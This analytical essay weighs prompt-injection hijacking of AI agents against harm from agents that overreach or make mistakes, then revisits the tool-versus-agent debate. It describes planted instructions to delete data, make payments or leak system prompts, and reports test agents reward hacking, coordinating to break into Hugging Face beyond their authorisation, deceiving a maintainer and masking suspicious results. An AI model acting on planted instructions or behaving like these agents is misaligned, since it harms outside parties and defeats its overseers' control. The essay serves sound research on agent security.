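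The figure people repeat from this report is a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, cases would triple in a year. But three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and Google gave no absolute count, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google reasonably expected attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper.

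The most alarming examples come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which describes a scam page for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's author had hidden 24 injection attempts in its code, labelled by technique, to make AI ad reviewers approve it. Some were in other languages or encodings. Unit 42 believed this was the first reported case of its kind, and knew of no confirmed success against an ad checker in actual use.

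On other pages, Unit 42 found instructions to delete the reader's database, sign the user up for a paid plan, and crash the machine the agent was running on. Destroying data made up 14.2% of the aims it recorded, second to producing irrelevant output at 28.6%. Khodayari and colleagues found far fewer destructive commands, most likely because Unit 42 drew on its own company's security monitoring rather than a general archive of the web. Unit 42 also rated severity by the attacker's intent, because defenders can see little of which injections succeed. It would therefore rate a hidden command to delete a database as critical even if no agent with a database ever read it.

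Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten examples that Forcepoint, another security company, collected from live sites. One contains a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and instructions for completing the payment. Another contains a command that deletes files and seems to target a backup directory. A third tells assistants to credit the site's author, suggest that readers hire him, and insert the word "cows" into their summaries.

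Sewani concludes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes", but he identifies no agent that obeyed the planted text and nobody who lost money. He only shows the text and explains what it would do. One of his examples might be a puzzle from a hacking competition rather than an attack. It contains a demand for an API key (a password that programs use) and an order not to reveal "the flag", which is what players call the hidden prize in these competitions.

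The reports overlap, too, so their cases can't be added together. The site with the PayPal instruction is also on Unit 42's list. Another of Sewani's pages contains an instruction for assistants to send the user to the site and then "Stop here". Khodayari and colleagues found nearly the same wording 1,262 times on a single host, quite possibly the one Sewani's page is on.

Sewani takes the shared wording across sites as a sign of organized tools, but people copying a line from a blog would leave much the same pattern. Khodayari and colleagues saw the same reuse but no evidence of coordination. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither the Google team nor the Forcepoint team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

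### Why prompt injection still tops the OWASP list

In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, published a new top ten for applications built on language models. SC Media reported that prompt injection came first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which roughly means giving a system more power than its job requires. People often cite this list as proof that prompt injection is the most common problem with AI systems.

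Until 2026, the ranking was based only on a vote by hundreds of practitioners on which risks they think matter most. The vote still counts most, but for the new edition the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder and co-chair, told the security company ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort them by risk. He said this was the first time there had been enough data to use in deciding the ranking.

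The vote and the incident data produced different rankings. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the final ranking still rested mainly on the vote, and quotes OWASP as saying that the disagreements "taught us more than the agreements did". Prompt injection was apparently one of those disagreements. It kept first place despite a relatively low number of recorded cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's headline makes the stronger claim that the top risk "almost didn't make it". Prompt injection would almost certainly not have come first on the incident data alone.

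The practitioners may have been judging how much prompt injection matters rather than how often it has happened, so a count of past cases doesn't prove them wrong. Someone voting on what matters most can consider how bad an attack could be, how hard it is to prevent and how fast agents are spreading, none of which the count measures.

The incident data also has problems. Vulnerability databases, including one that lists EchoLeak, record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so a record in OWASP's collection may describe something that hurt nobody. The categories also mix causes with consequences. If an injected email makes an agent leak a client list, someone classifying the case could reasonably file it under prompt injection or under disclosure of sensitive information, and choosing disclosure would lower the count of prompt injections. Victims also can't report leaks they don't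 notice.

Because of these problems, the low count is only weak evidence that hijacking is rare. But the claim that hijacking is the most widespread realized risk needs a count of actual incidents, and the vote provides no evidence of how common they are. The one time OWASP compared its vote with such a count, prompt injection ranked lower in the count than in the vote.

### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

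Most of the people caught planting instructions have been anonymous or obscure, but in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud, one of the world's large cloud providers, turned out to be doing it to its own customers. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes the incident using the company's statement and the account of the developer who discovered it.

The developer, who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, had an AI agent run routine queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, many of the calls began to fail. Some returned a long block of English text addressed to the agent instead of an ordinary error message. According to the text, an "analysis proxy" required proof of the client's identity. The requested details were unrelated to the queries and included the computer's login name, the user's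 email address from the programming tool Git, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's own instructions, task and limits.

He sent nothing and tried to find out where the text came from. A separate program that checked the server's certificate (the digital proof of a site's identity) showed that the connection was to Alibaba Cloud. The text also appeared outside the official tool, but only when a request carried that tool's exact identifying string. When he changed the string slightly, he got ordinary errors again. These results come from one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce them.

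Alibaba Cloud then confirmed the main point. It said that frequent calls from a user's agent had triggered a control against automated abuse, that the prompt was meant to distinguish suspicious traffic from normal use, and that it would have used the information only for security. It also said that it would take such measures in future only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer send them as prompts. This does not fully explain why the developer also received the text after a single request. The Hacker News pointed out that the earlier hour of heavy use might have caused his account to be flagged, but nobody has established whether it did.

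As far as anyone knows, the attempt failed. There is no sign that any agent, his or anyone else's, returned the data, though the company hasn't said whether it received any. The company's motive resembled that of the site owners who set traps for AI visitors, but it asked for far more, and it asked its own paying customers' agents.

It also shows the limits of deciding what to trust by its source. The customer had chosen the provider, installed its official tool and told his agent to use it. He had vouched for the service as a source of facts about his servers, but not as a source of orders to hand over his email address. Those orders were therefore untrusted content, even though a secure connection confirmed that they came from the right company. A filter that blocked suspicious websites would not have blocked the provider's.

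### Looking for victims

Confirming that an injection harmed someone requires evidence that an agent in real use obeyed the planted text and that somebody lost something as a result. Each case so far lacks part of that evidence. In EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the agents obeyed, but the attackers were researchers, and the vendors fixed the flaws with no known victims. The scam advertiser and whoever wrote the PayPal instruction planted their text on live sites, but nobody has shown that an agent obeyed it. At Alibaba Cloud, a real customer's agent received an instruction from a real company, and the customer noticed it.

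Khodayari and colleagues, Google, Unit 42 and Sewani all searched for planted text, which looks the same whether or not any agent has obeyed it. Their surveys show that attempts are common, mostly crude and often not meant to hurt anyone, but cannot show how many victims there were in 2025 and 2026, if any, or how much money was lost. Evidence about victims would come mainly from companies' incident reports and agents' logs.

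Some harm probably goes uncounted. Before the scam advertisement, Unit 42 considered most real cases low in impact. Its examples include job applicants who hid a line in their résumés for AI screeners, and scientists who did the same in their papers to get favourable reviews. If a hidden line worked, it hurt another applicant or author, who got a rejection that looked like any other. The employer or journal that trusted the AI's verdict had no reason to look for hidden text.

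## Harm from agents that nobody hijacked, and how the two compare

Most of the known hijackings are researchers' demonstrations, and nobody has shown that the instructions planted on live web pages have cost anyone money. Victims are easier to name when agents went wrong without an outsider redirecting them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hijacking is the most widespread risk of these agents to have become real only if it is more widespread than cases like this one.

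### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to obtain a secret string, the flag. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way, and OpenAI intended every agent to work alone and without internet access.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass, and on 8 July some found a way to leave messages for each other. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that came up on this improvised message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

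OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to its records. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced roughly 1,200 agents to the message board, where the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

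Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, obtained internal credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data and stored some of it, at least partly encrypted, in public places. One agent altered a private source repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the change never reached a product.

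Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but it had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. The agents also misused a customer's computing space at a second company and a user's account at a third, though OpenAI found no evidence of damage to either company's own systems.

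Most of the attacking agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not fully establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, for example, its security staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised there was no need to stop it.

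All of these agents were being tested. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. This result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells those products, but it is a good reason not to treat the attack as typical of agents in ordinary use.

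### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer (the program that would grade them) worked. OpenAI, by contrast, describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

A language model classified the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It could assign each agent several motives, and it tagged 97 with an interest in the scorer and 89 with an interest in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one primary motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

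Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, and they concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, hoping to find something that would help them fool the scorer. In fact, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so an agent could have passed by submitting the computed flag.

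The classification is rough. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check it carefully, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, because three people could not have read the transcripts in six days. OpenAI set the period they studied, and they could not run the main research model. An agent's written reasoning may also not reflect what drove its behaviour. Still, the agents' interest in the scorer fits the rest of their activity, most of which went into projects to deceive it.

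On this evidence, the attack was mostly overreach. The agents were trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set them, but many recognized that they did not have permission for the methods they used, which makes the attack hard to describe as a mistake. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, the investigators' scans found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

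The agents did observe some limits, though odd ones. One asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset. The agent that had found the first way to extract files from Hugging Face's servers vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had asked complied.

The cause could reasonably be called a misaligned goal instead. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill, but the agents were pursuing a passing score, and a score obtained by cheating doesn't measure skill. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as designed. It also found that training had rewarded some agents for probing systems beyond their task, and that such probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. If training gave the model its own goal of getting the score by any means, "overreach" is too mild a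 word.

Some agents also gave up their own chances of passing by running experiments likely to crash or end their own runs, so that the others could learn from the results. Nobody had asked them to look after a "collective", as they called it. But all of the collective's projects were aimed at beating the same test, and many of these agents believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. Overreach seems the simpler explanation, although the boundary is not sharp when the overreach is cheating on the task itself.

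People who have studied the incident closely disagree about how alarming it is. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One of the three investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. Both could be right, because an agent can do a lot of damage without wanting to harm anybody if it treats other people's property as a means to a score.

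The message board further complicates the comparison with hijacking. Its messages were untrusted content in the sense used here, because no principal had written or vouched for them, and many contained instructions. One agent with a large budget issued hundreds of assignments. More than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in, and for 25 of the 100 in the sample, the motives included a direct assignment or division of labour. OpenAI lists messages that "caused those models to deviate from their goal" among the causes of the incident.

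When an agent attacks a company because a message from an agent it doesn't know told it to, something very like a prompt injection has happened. But the agent that started the board wasn't following a message. It was stuck on an impossible task and was asking for help. Most agents that joined later also gave reasons connected with their own tests. The messages explain how the attack grew to 700 agents better than why it began.

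### Other agents under test

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first public statement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* reports that the models reached a production database, and that one agent made a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines.

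Humans caused at least part of this. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. This account comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. An agent that attacks a real company because it believes the target is fictional has made an understandable mistake. If it noticed signs that the target was real and continued anyway, it overreached. Anthropic mainly blamed the test software and its own operations, which fits a mistake better but does not rule out overreach.

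The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet. It also disabled the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 test runs in July. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm in any run.

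The 10 runs are 8% of the total, but this figure is weak evidence of how often products misbehave, because the institute had removed safeguards that the products normally have. The runs are better evidence of why agents misbehave. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Impossible tasks explain much of the Hugging Face attack, but they cannot explain those runs.

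Overreach is therefore the most likely description, though mistakes may also have contributed. Some of the institute's prompts were misconfigured. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* reports that the institute also cannot yet establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Inventing supporters to mislead a maintainer is clearly deception, but the agent might have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise.

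Mondaq also reports that the agent sent messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. An agent that no outsider had hijacked was therefore attempting prompt injection against other people's agents. The incident counts as both overreach and attempted injection, because the overreach led to the injection attempt.

Much less is public about the Australian case. The TechRadar columnist lists the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance, among the outside systems affected by agents in training or evaluation. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. The columnist does not describe any loss to patients or the agent's task, and the case can't be classified well without knowing the task. The agent could have ignored a limit while looking for information it needed, or mistaken a live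 government site for a test page. The case is best recorded as an unauthorized intrusion with an unknown cause.

Mondaq's comparison of the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK institute cases concludes that none of them happened in ordinary commercial use. The best-documented hijackings are also mostly tests, but the two groups differ in who bore the consequences. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, extracted data in their own tests. Hugging Face and the people whose machines ran the malicious package had not agreed to take part in any test.

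### Agents in ordinary use

For agents in ordinary use, the most careful list is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. In June 2026 it contained 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own evaluations, and two came anonymously from companies. The other 24 came from public documents, and METR believes most of those occurred in real use.

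METR (2026) scores each case for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, and for deceptiveness, which is the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both. In five, the agent did something that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the record of what it had done.

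One such agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and then widened its margin of error so its result would not look suspiciously precise. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes this case and notes that METR does not conclude from its findings that agents have coherent long-term goals. The behaviour could mislead anyone who relied on the result, but it is much less serious than breaking into a company.

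METR's list leaves out hijackings and honest mistakes, so it can't be used to rank the causes. It also depends heavily on which developers publish their findings. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it releases with its models, supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, and OpenAI supplied the other three. A developer that investigates its models thoroughly and reports what it finds will look worse on such a list than one that does neither.

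Surveys cover more businesses, but their questions are much vaguer. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* reports two of them. In one, by the security company Salt Labs, nearly half of respondents had seen an agent do something that nobody intended or authorized. In the other, by the software company ServiceNow, 88% of British firms had experienced an agent-related security incident in the past year. Both companies have something to gain from alarming answers.

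The Salt Labs question is the more useful of the two because it is about what agents did. But a respondent could answer yes whether an agent had once edited the wrong file, deleted a database, or obeyed a malicious email. The survey does not establish what caused most of the yes answers, but it was probably mistakes, which require neither an attacker nor an agent willing to break a rule it understands.

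Another count, described in Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026), started with 183,420 online posts that might show an AI acting deceptively and ended with 698 distinct incidents. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319 in six months. A language model did the first screening, and most of the posts give only one side of the story. More people were presumably using agents by the end of the period, so the rise may not mean that each agent had become less reliable.

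### Counts that mix the causes

A fair comparison needs one count that covers both hijacking and the other causes. The Agent Incident Ledger, compiled by the AI security company Manifold, seems suited to this. It covers incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend, whether through hijacking, overreach or mistakes, but excludes people who deliberately use agents to attack others. As of 30 October 2026, it contained 59 publicly reported incidents, dating from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

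The ledger is limited by what companies disclosed. They fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents, or about 14 of the 59, and the exact model and version in only 12%. A ranking of causes would rest on those 14 cases and a good deal of inference, and a few different judgements could reverse it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) had already argued in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing public data are a poor basis for working out why an agent caused harm.

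Disclosure delays also distort the record. Companies disclosed incidents a median of 70 days after the first harmful action. If that delay is typical, about half of the incidents that began around 21 August were still undisclosed on 30 October, as were a larger share of those that began later.

Disclosures also come in batches. The TechRadar columnist writes that between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions by agents in training or evaluation. A sudden rise in the ledger could therefore come from companies searching old records rather than from a change in how agents behave. The columnist's tally of such actions is probably over 80, more than the entire ledger, even though the tally covers a narrower class of events. The two counts must use different rules for what to include or what makes a single incident.

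Manifold sells security for AI systems, so it benefits from a long list. It may not benefit from blaming one cause over another, since a customer might buy protection against any of them.

Only one count has more cases of hijacking than of harm from agents that nobody hijacked. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) describes the Orca AI Incident Archive, an open database attached to a commercial product that routes requests to AI models. In September 2026 it contained 354 records, of which 45 were labelled "indirect prompt injection" and 25 "runaway agent". Taken at face value, these figures mean that hijacking is nearly twice as common as agents running out of control.

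But only 127 of the 354 records involve confirmed harm, and the label counts also include records without it. The archive includes 85 pieces of research and 46 software vulnerabilities. Prompt injection is probably overrepresented among these, because researchers look for such flaws and vendors fix many before anyone gets hurt. A record can also have more than one label. The 45 and the 25 therefore compare how much people have documented each problem, not how much harm each has done. People who used agents as weapons are the subject of 51 records, more than have either label.

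Official reporting may eventually separate the causes better. In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on "control incidents". In these incidents, a highly capable agent takes a significant action that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. The definition covers overreach but excludes hijacking. But the guidance is mainly for organizations that train and test advanced agents, so it may do little to improve counts of incidents in ordinary businesses.

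### Hijacking and the other causes compared

The table, which leaves out deliberate misuse, puts each cause beside the measures that could make it "widespread".

| Measure | Hijacking | Overreach | Mistakes | Misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Agents that read untrusted content | Every agent that can act | Every agent that can act | Unknown, since it depends on what training has instilled |
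| Attempts | Thousands of instructions planted on public web pages, most of them crude | None, because there is no attacker | None | None |
| Confirmed incidents | 45 labelled records in the Orca archive, with or without harm | Hugging Face, most or all of the UK institute's 10 runs, and most of METR's 44 cases | Anthropic's tests, on the company's explanation, and probably much of what Salt Labs' respondents saw | None beyond dispute |
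| Worst documented damage | Confidential data that researchers extracted in their own tests | Commands run on 41 production servers and four private code repositories taken | Access to a production database and a malicious package on 15 systems | The Hugging Face attack, if getting the score was the agents' own aim |

The empirical claim holds on attempts and fails on exposure, but both results follow from the definitions alone.

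The claim fails on the incidents confirmed so far, though not decisively, because many hijackings could have gone unnoticed. Developers keep full transcripts of the agents they test, and OpenAI could give its investigators more than a thousand of them, but a small business whose mail agent forwards a price list to a stranger may keep no record at all. Even with its transcripts, OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to recognize its own agents' part in it. The claim could therefore be true without anyone being able to show it. But plenty of mistakes also go unreported, so the other causes could be undercounted too.

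The claim fails most clearly on damage. For agents in ordinary use, the evidence is still mostly of actions that nobody intended. My best guess from the surveys is that mistakes are the most common of these risks to have come true, and it would be the same without the laboratory incidents. A defender could object that the largest losses came from tests with safeguards turned off, and that people who use agents at work care about products. Leaving out those tests removes the worst overreach from the comparison without adding any victims of hijacking.

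## What the tool-versus-agent debate said would make agents dangerous

We can fairly ask where each person who argued about tools and agents between 2011 and 2019 thought the danger would come from, and whether a stranger could cause it by writing something the machine would read. They had no language-model agents to study, so we shouldn't expect them to have described an email with hidden instructions.

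### Karnofsky's fixed data

The argument began with a phone call. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky spoke to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit Karnofsky would criticize a year later. They continued by email until late June. In the exchange they published, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed an imaginary machine that Karnofsky called the Google Maps AGI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine at least as capable as people at every kind of intellectual work.)

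Karnofsky wrote the machine out as a few lines of code. It works out what the user wants and turns this into a score for outcomes. Then it goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome of each from its stored data, and keeps the action with the best score. In symbols, it finds

A* = the action A that maximizes U(f(A, D))

where U is the score built from the user's request, f the prediction function and D the data. The last line of code reports A* to the user. An agent would carry out A* instead. Karnofsky specified that D was fixed, and larger than any human could process.

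Karnofsky used the same first step in his 2012 definitions of tool and agent. By then people had objected that a machine may need to collect data before it can score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. He replied that a tool takes its existing data as given. If it needs more, it can use a few simple actions its programmers approved in advance, such as querying Google, or explain to its user what to collect and why. Its developers might later drop human review of particular steps, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

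All these precautions concern what the machine does to get its data. A query to Google seems safe because it changes almost nothing in the world. Karnofsky did not discuss who had written the answer. The translation bureau's mail assistant also ran a harmless query when it searched for the weekend's messages, but one of the eleven results came from the stranger.

His plan to relax the reviews gradually has a related weakness, because a trial tests a step only on the material in the trial. Suppose a developer reviews an agent's work on 1,000 random web pages. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions in about one in 124,000 Common Crawl pages. At that rate, the chance that the trial includes none is over 99%. The developer would see a perfect record and drop the review. This kind of testing works well for faults that occur at random, but an attacker can wait until the reviews have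 stopped.

Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, relies on changing data. In a footnote to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen pointed out that drivers' phones constantly send it traffic data, and that people who suffer from its directions sometimes "try to manipulate it back". Suppose the map estimates 20 minutes by a side street and 25 by the main road. A resident of the side street who is tired of the traffic falsely reports a crash there, the estimate for that route rises to 30 minutes, and the map sends drivers down the main road instead.

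The resident has steered someone else's tool by writing a little of its data. In Karnofsky's formula, she changed D and therefore the prediction f(A, D), but she left U alone, since the drivers still want the fastest route and the map still searches for it. False data can make a machine of this design predict wrongly, but it can't change the machine's goal. In a language-model agent, the request and the data are in the same context, so a stranger may be able to change both.

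Karnofsky thought the main danger came from agents. If experts built an AGI to maximize a carefully designed "Friendly" utility function and switched it on, he put the probability of a disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked their reasoning. The designers might have chosen the wrong values or expressed the right ones badly. The AGI's model of the world might also contain a flaw that appeared only after the AGI had made large changes. To show that safety proofs can fail, he quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who compared them with proofs that a cryptographic scheme is secure, which often turn out to be wrong. Cryptographic proofs concern an opponent trying to break in, but Karnofsky's essay includes no such opponent. The "security measures" he called for were meant to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

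With a tool, he worried about the user. He told Tallinn that the Google Maps AGI would be dangerous in the hands of someone greedy or malicious, but that he thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people. The owner of the translation bureau is well-meaning, and so is not the kind of user he worried about.

### Tallinn's master program

Tallinn came closer to describing the systems that companies later built. He argued that a machine that only answers questions is unstable, because somebody can connect it to a trivial "master" program that has a goal, queries the machine for what to do, carries out the answer and repeats. In his example, the program repeatedly queries the machine for the best data to send over the internet in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. A language-model agent runs in roughly the same loop.

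Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, and he called doing that "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

Tallinn also mentioned attackers twice. In late May he suggested that if several groups had such machines, each would face pressure to sabotage the others'. Karnofsky agreed but thought it hardly mattered, because the first unscrupulous group to switch its machine on would probably win before it had rivals to fear. In June Tallinn wrote that AIs with narrow abilities would leave themselves and their sponsors open to attacks in areas where the AIs were incompetent. A mail agent that writes excellent summaries but can't tell a stranger's order from its owner's fits this description well.

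He did not describe such an attack or say that it might turn the machine against its sponsor. The remark was part of an argument about how powerful a team of people and narrow AIs could become. In his reply, Karnofsky disputed that the machine would be narrow but did not mention attacks, and the subject did not come up again.

Tallinn wanted to limit how a powerful machine interacts with its environment, which he compared to keeping it in a box. The box was meant to protect the world from the machine. It would also have protected the machine from strangers, since an agent that can't read email can't follow instructions hidden in one, but neither man gave that as a reason for it.

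### Yudkowsky's hidden dangers

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky's machine sounded harmless only because Karnofsky described it in English. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he called it a planning oracle and went through the parts Karnofsky had left unexplained.

The first was the search for a good action. Google Maps does not check every route, and no machine could check every possible action. Any such machine has to take shortcuts, so its answer depends on the shortcuts as well as on what the user wanted. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20. A machine that improved on this would have to do original research and write its own programs.

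The second problem was explaining the machine's recommendations. A chess computer can recommend a move, but its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not check that the protein would fold as promised. Designers might therefore require the machine to produce plans that users can understand, but it would then be choosing what to tell people based on how it would affect them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The machine tells him that he will certainly die of it soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

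In these examples, harm occurs because the mathematics selects something other than what people meant. The only people involved are the programmers and the user. Yudkowsky described the machine as a program with a webcam for input and a monitor for output, whose choices depend on the monitor, the people looking at it and the rest of the world. He did not consider that someone might show the webcam a sign with instructions for the machine.

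The one exception is a single sentence. To illustrate the skills that AI safety needs, Yudkowsky described a specialist who reads the mathematical specification of a decision theory (a rule for choosing actions), sees that an agent following it would be "vulnerable to blackmail", and designs a rule without that weakness. This is the closest Yudkowsky came to describing hijacking, because a blackmailer is an outsider who controls the agent by sending it a message.

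I would still count Yudkowsky's mention of blackmail as a near miss. Blackmail depends on an agent's existing goals, because the victim complies to prevent something it already wants to avoid. The stranger who wrote to the translation bureau made no threat or offer. His message worked because the assistant took it as an instruction. An agent with a perfect defence against threats could still have sent him the price lists. Besides, Yudkowsky mentioned blackmail to show what kind of expert he wanted to hire, and did not return to it when he listed the dangers of oracles.

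Yudkowsky was right that "Just make suggestions" is "just more English" and falls far short of a working safeguard. Developers of language-model agents now write such rules into system prompts, in ordinary English, and hope that training has made the model follow them. He objected that English is too vague to specify what a machine will do. A further problem with these systems is that strangers can also write instructions to them in English.

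### Gwern on why agents would win

Gwern published his essay in 2016 and has revised it since. He accepted that agents can do harm but argued that limiting AI to tools would not prevent that harm, because agents would be cheaper and more intelligent than tools.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a human reviewer accounts for a share h of the total time, even infinitely fast software cannot speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/h. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can never run more than twice as fast. Its owner therefore has a reason to remove the person, and the reason gets stronger as the software improves. Gwern added that reviewers also become less useful, since people check less as they come to trust a system.

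His argument about intelligence is less obvious. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so it should be able to match any tool, and it does better wherever acting helps it learn, such as when it can choose which examples to study. In one simple problem, a learner that receives random examples needs a number proportional to 1/ε to reach an error rate of ε, while one that chooses its own examples needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 1,000 examples against about ten, ignoring constant factors. Gwern extended the point to image classifiers that search Google Images for the most useful picture, and to systems that consult databases, other software or the internet.

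Gwern's argument drops the fixed data in Karnofsky's proposal for a good reason: a machine that finds what it needs to read will be better than one that doesn't. But strangers can write in many of the places it will look. Gwern counted what the machine gains by reading widely and left out what those strangers gain when it reads their text.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions outsiders only in passing. Besides the people who try to manipulate Google Maps, Gwern mentioned adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, while explaining that one design handles them better than another. He also listed things that might slow the adoption of agents, including the fear that many systems could fail together, "like hacking a drone fleet". This brief parenthetical example resembles prompt injection in that an outsider takes control of someone else's agents and one method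 works on all of them at once. (A message that hijacks one copy of a mail agent will probably work on other copies too.) But Gwern presented hacking as a reason customers might hesitate, and he did not connect it with what agents read.

### Bostrom on operators and searches

Gwern's notes quote several passages from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One concerns an oracle that works exactly as intended but is still dangerous because it would be "a source of immense power" for its operator, who might use that power for bad ends or harm herself by asking the wrong questions. Bostrom thought the rules for which questions to ask, in which order, and how to report and share the answers could matter a great deal. He also considered an oracle that declines to answer when it predicts that answering would be catastrophic. The danger here comes from a principal who misuses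 the oracle, like the owner who has her agent send forged invoices.

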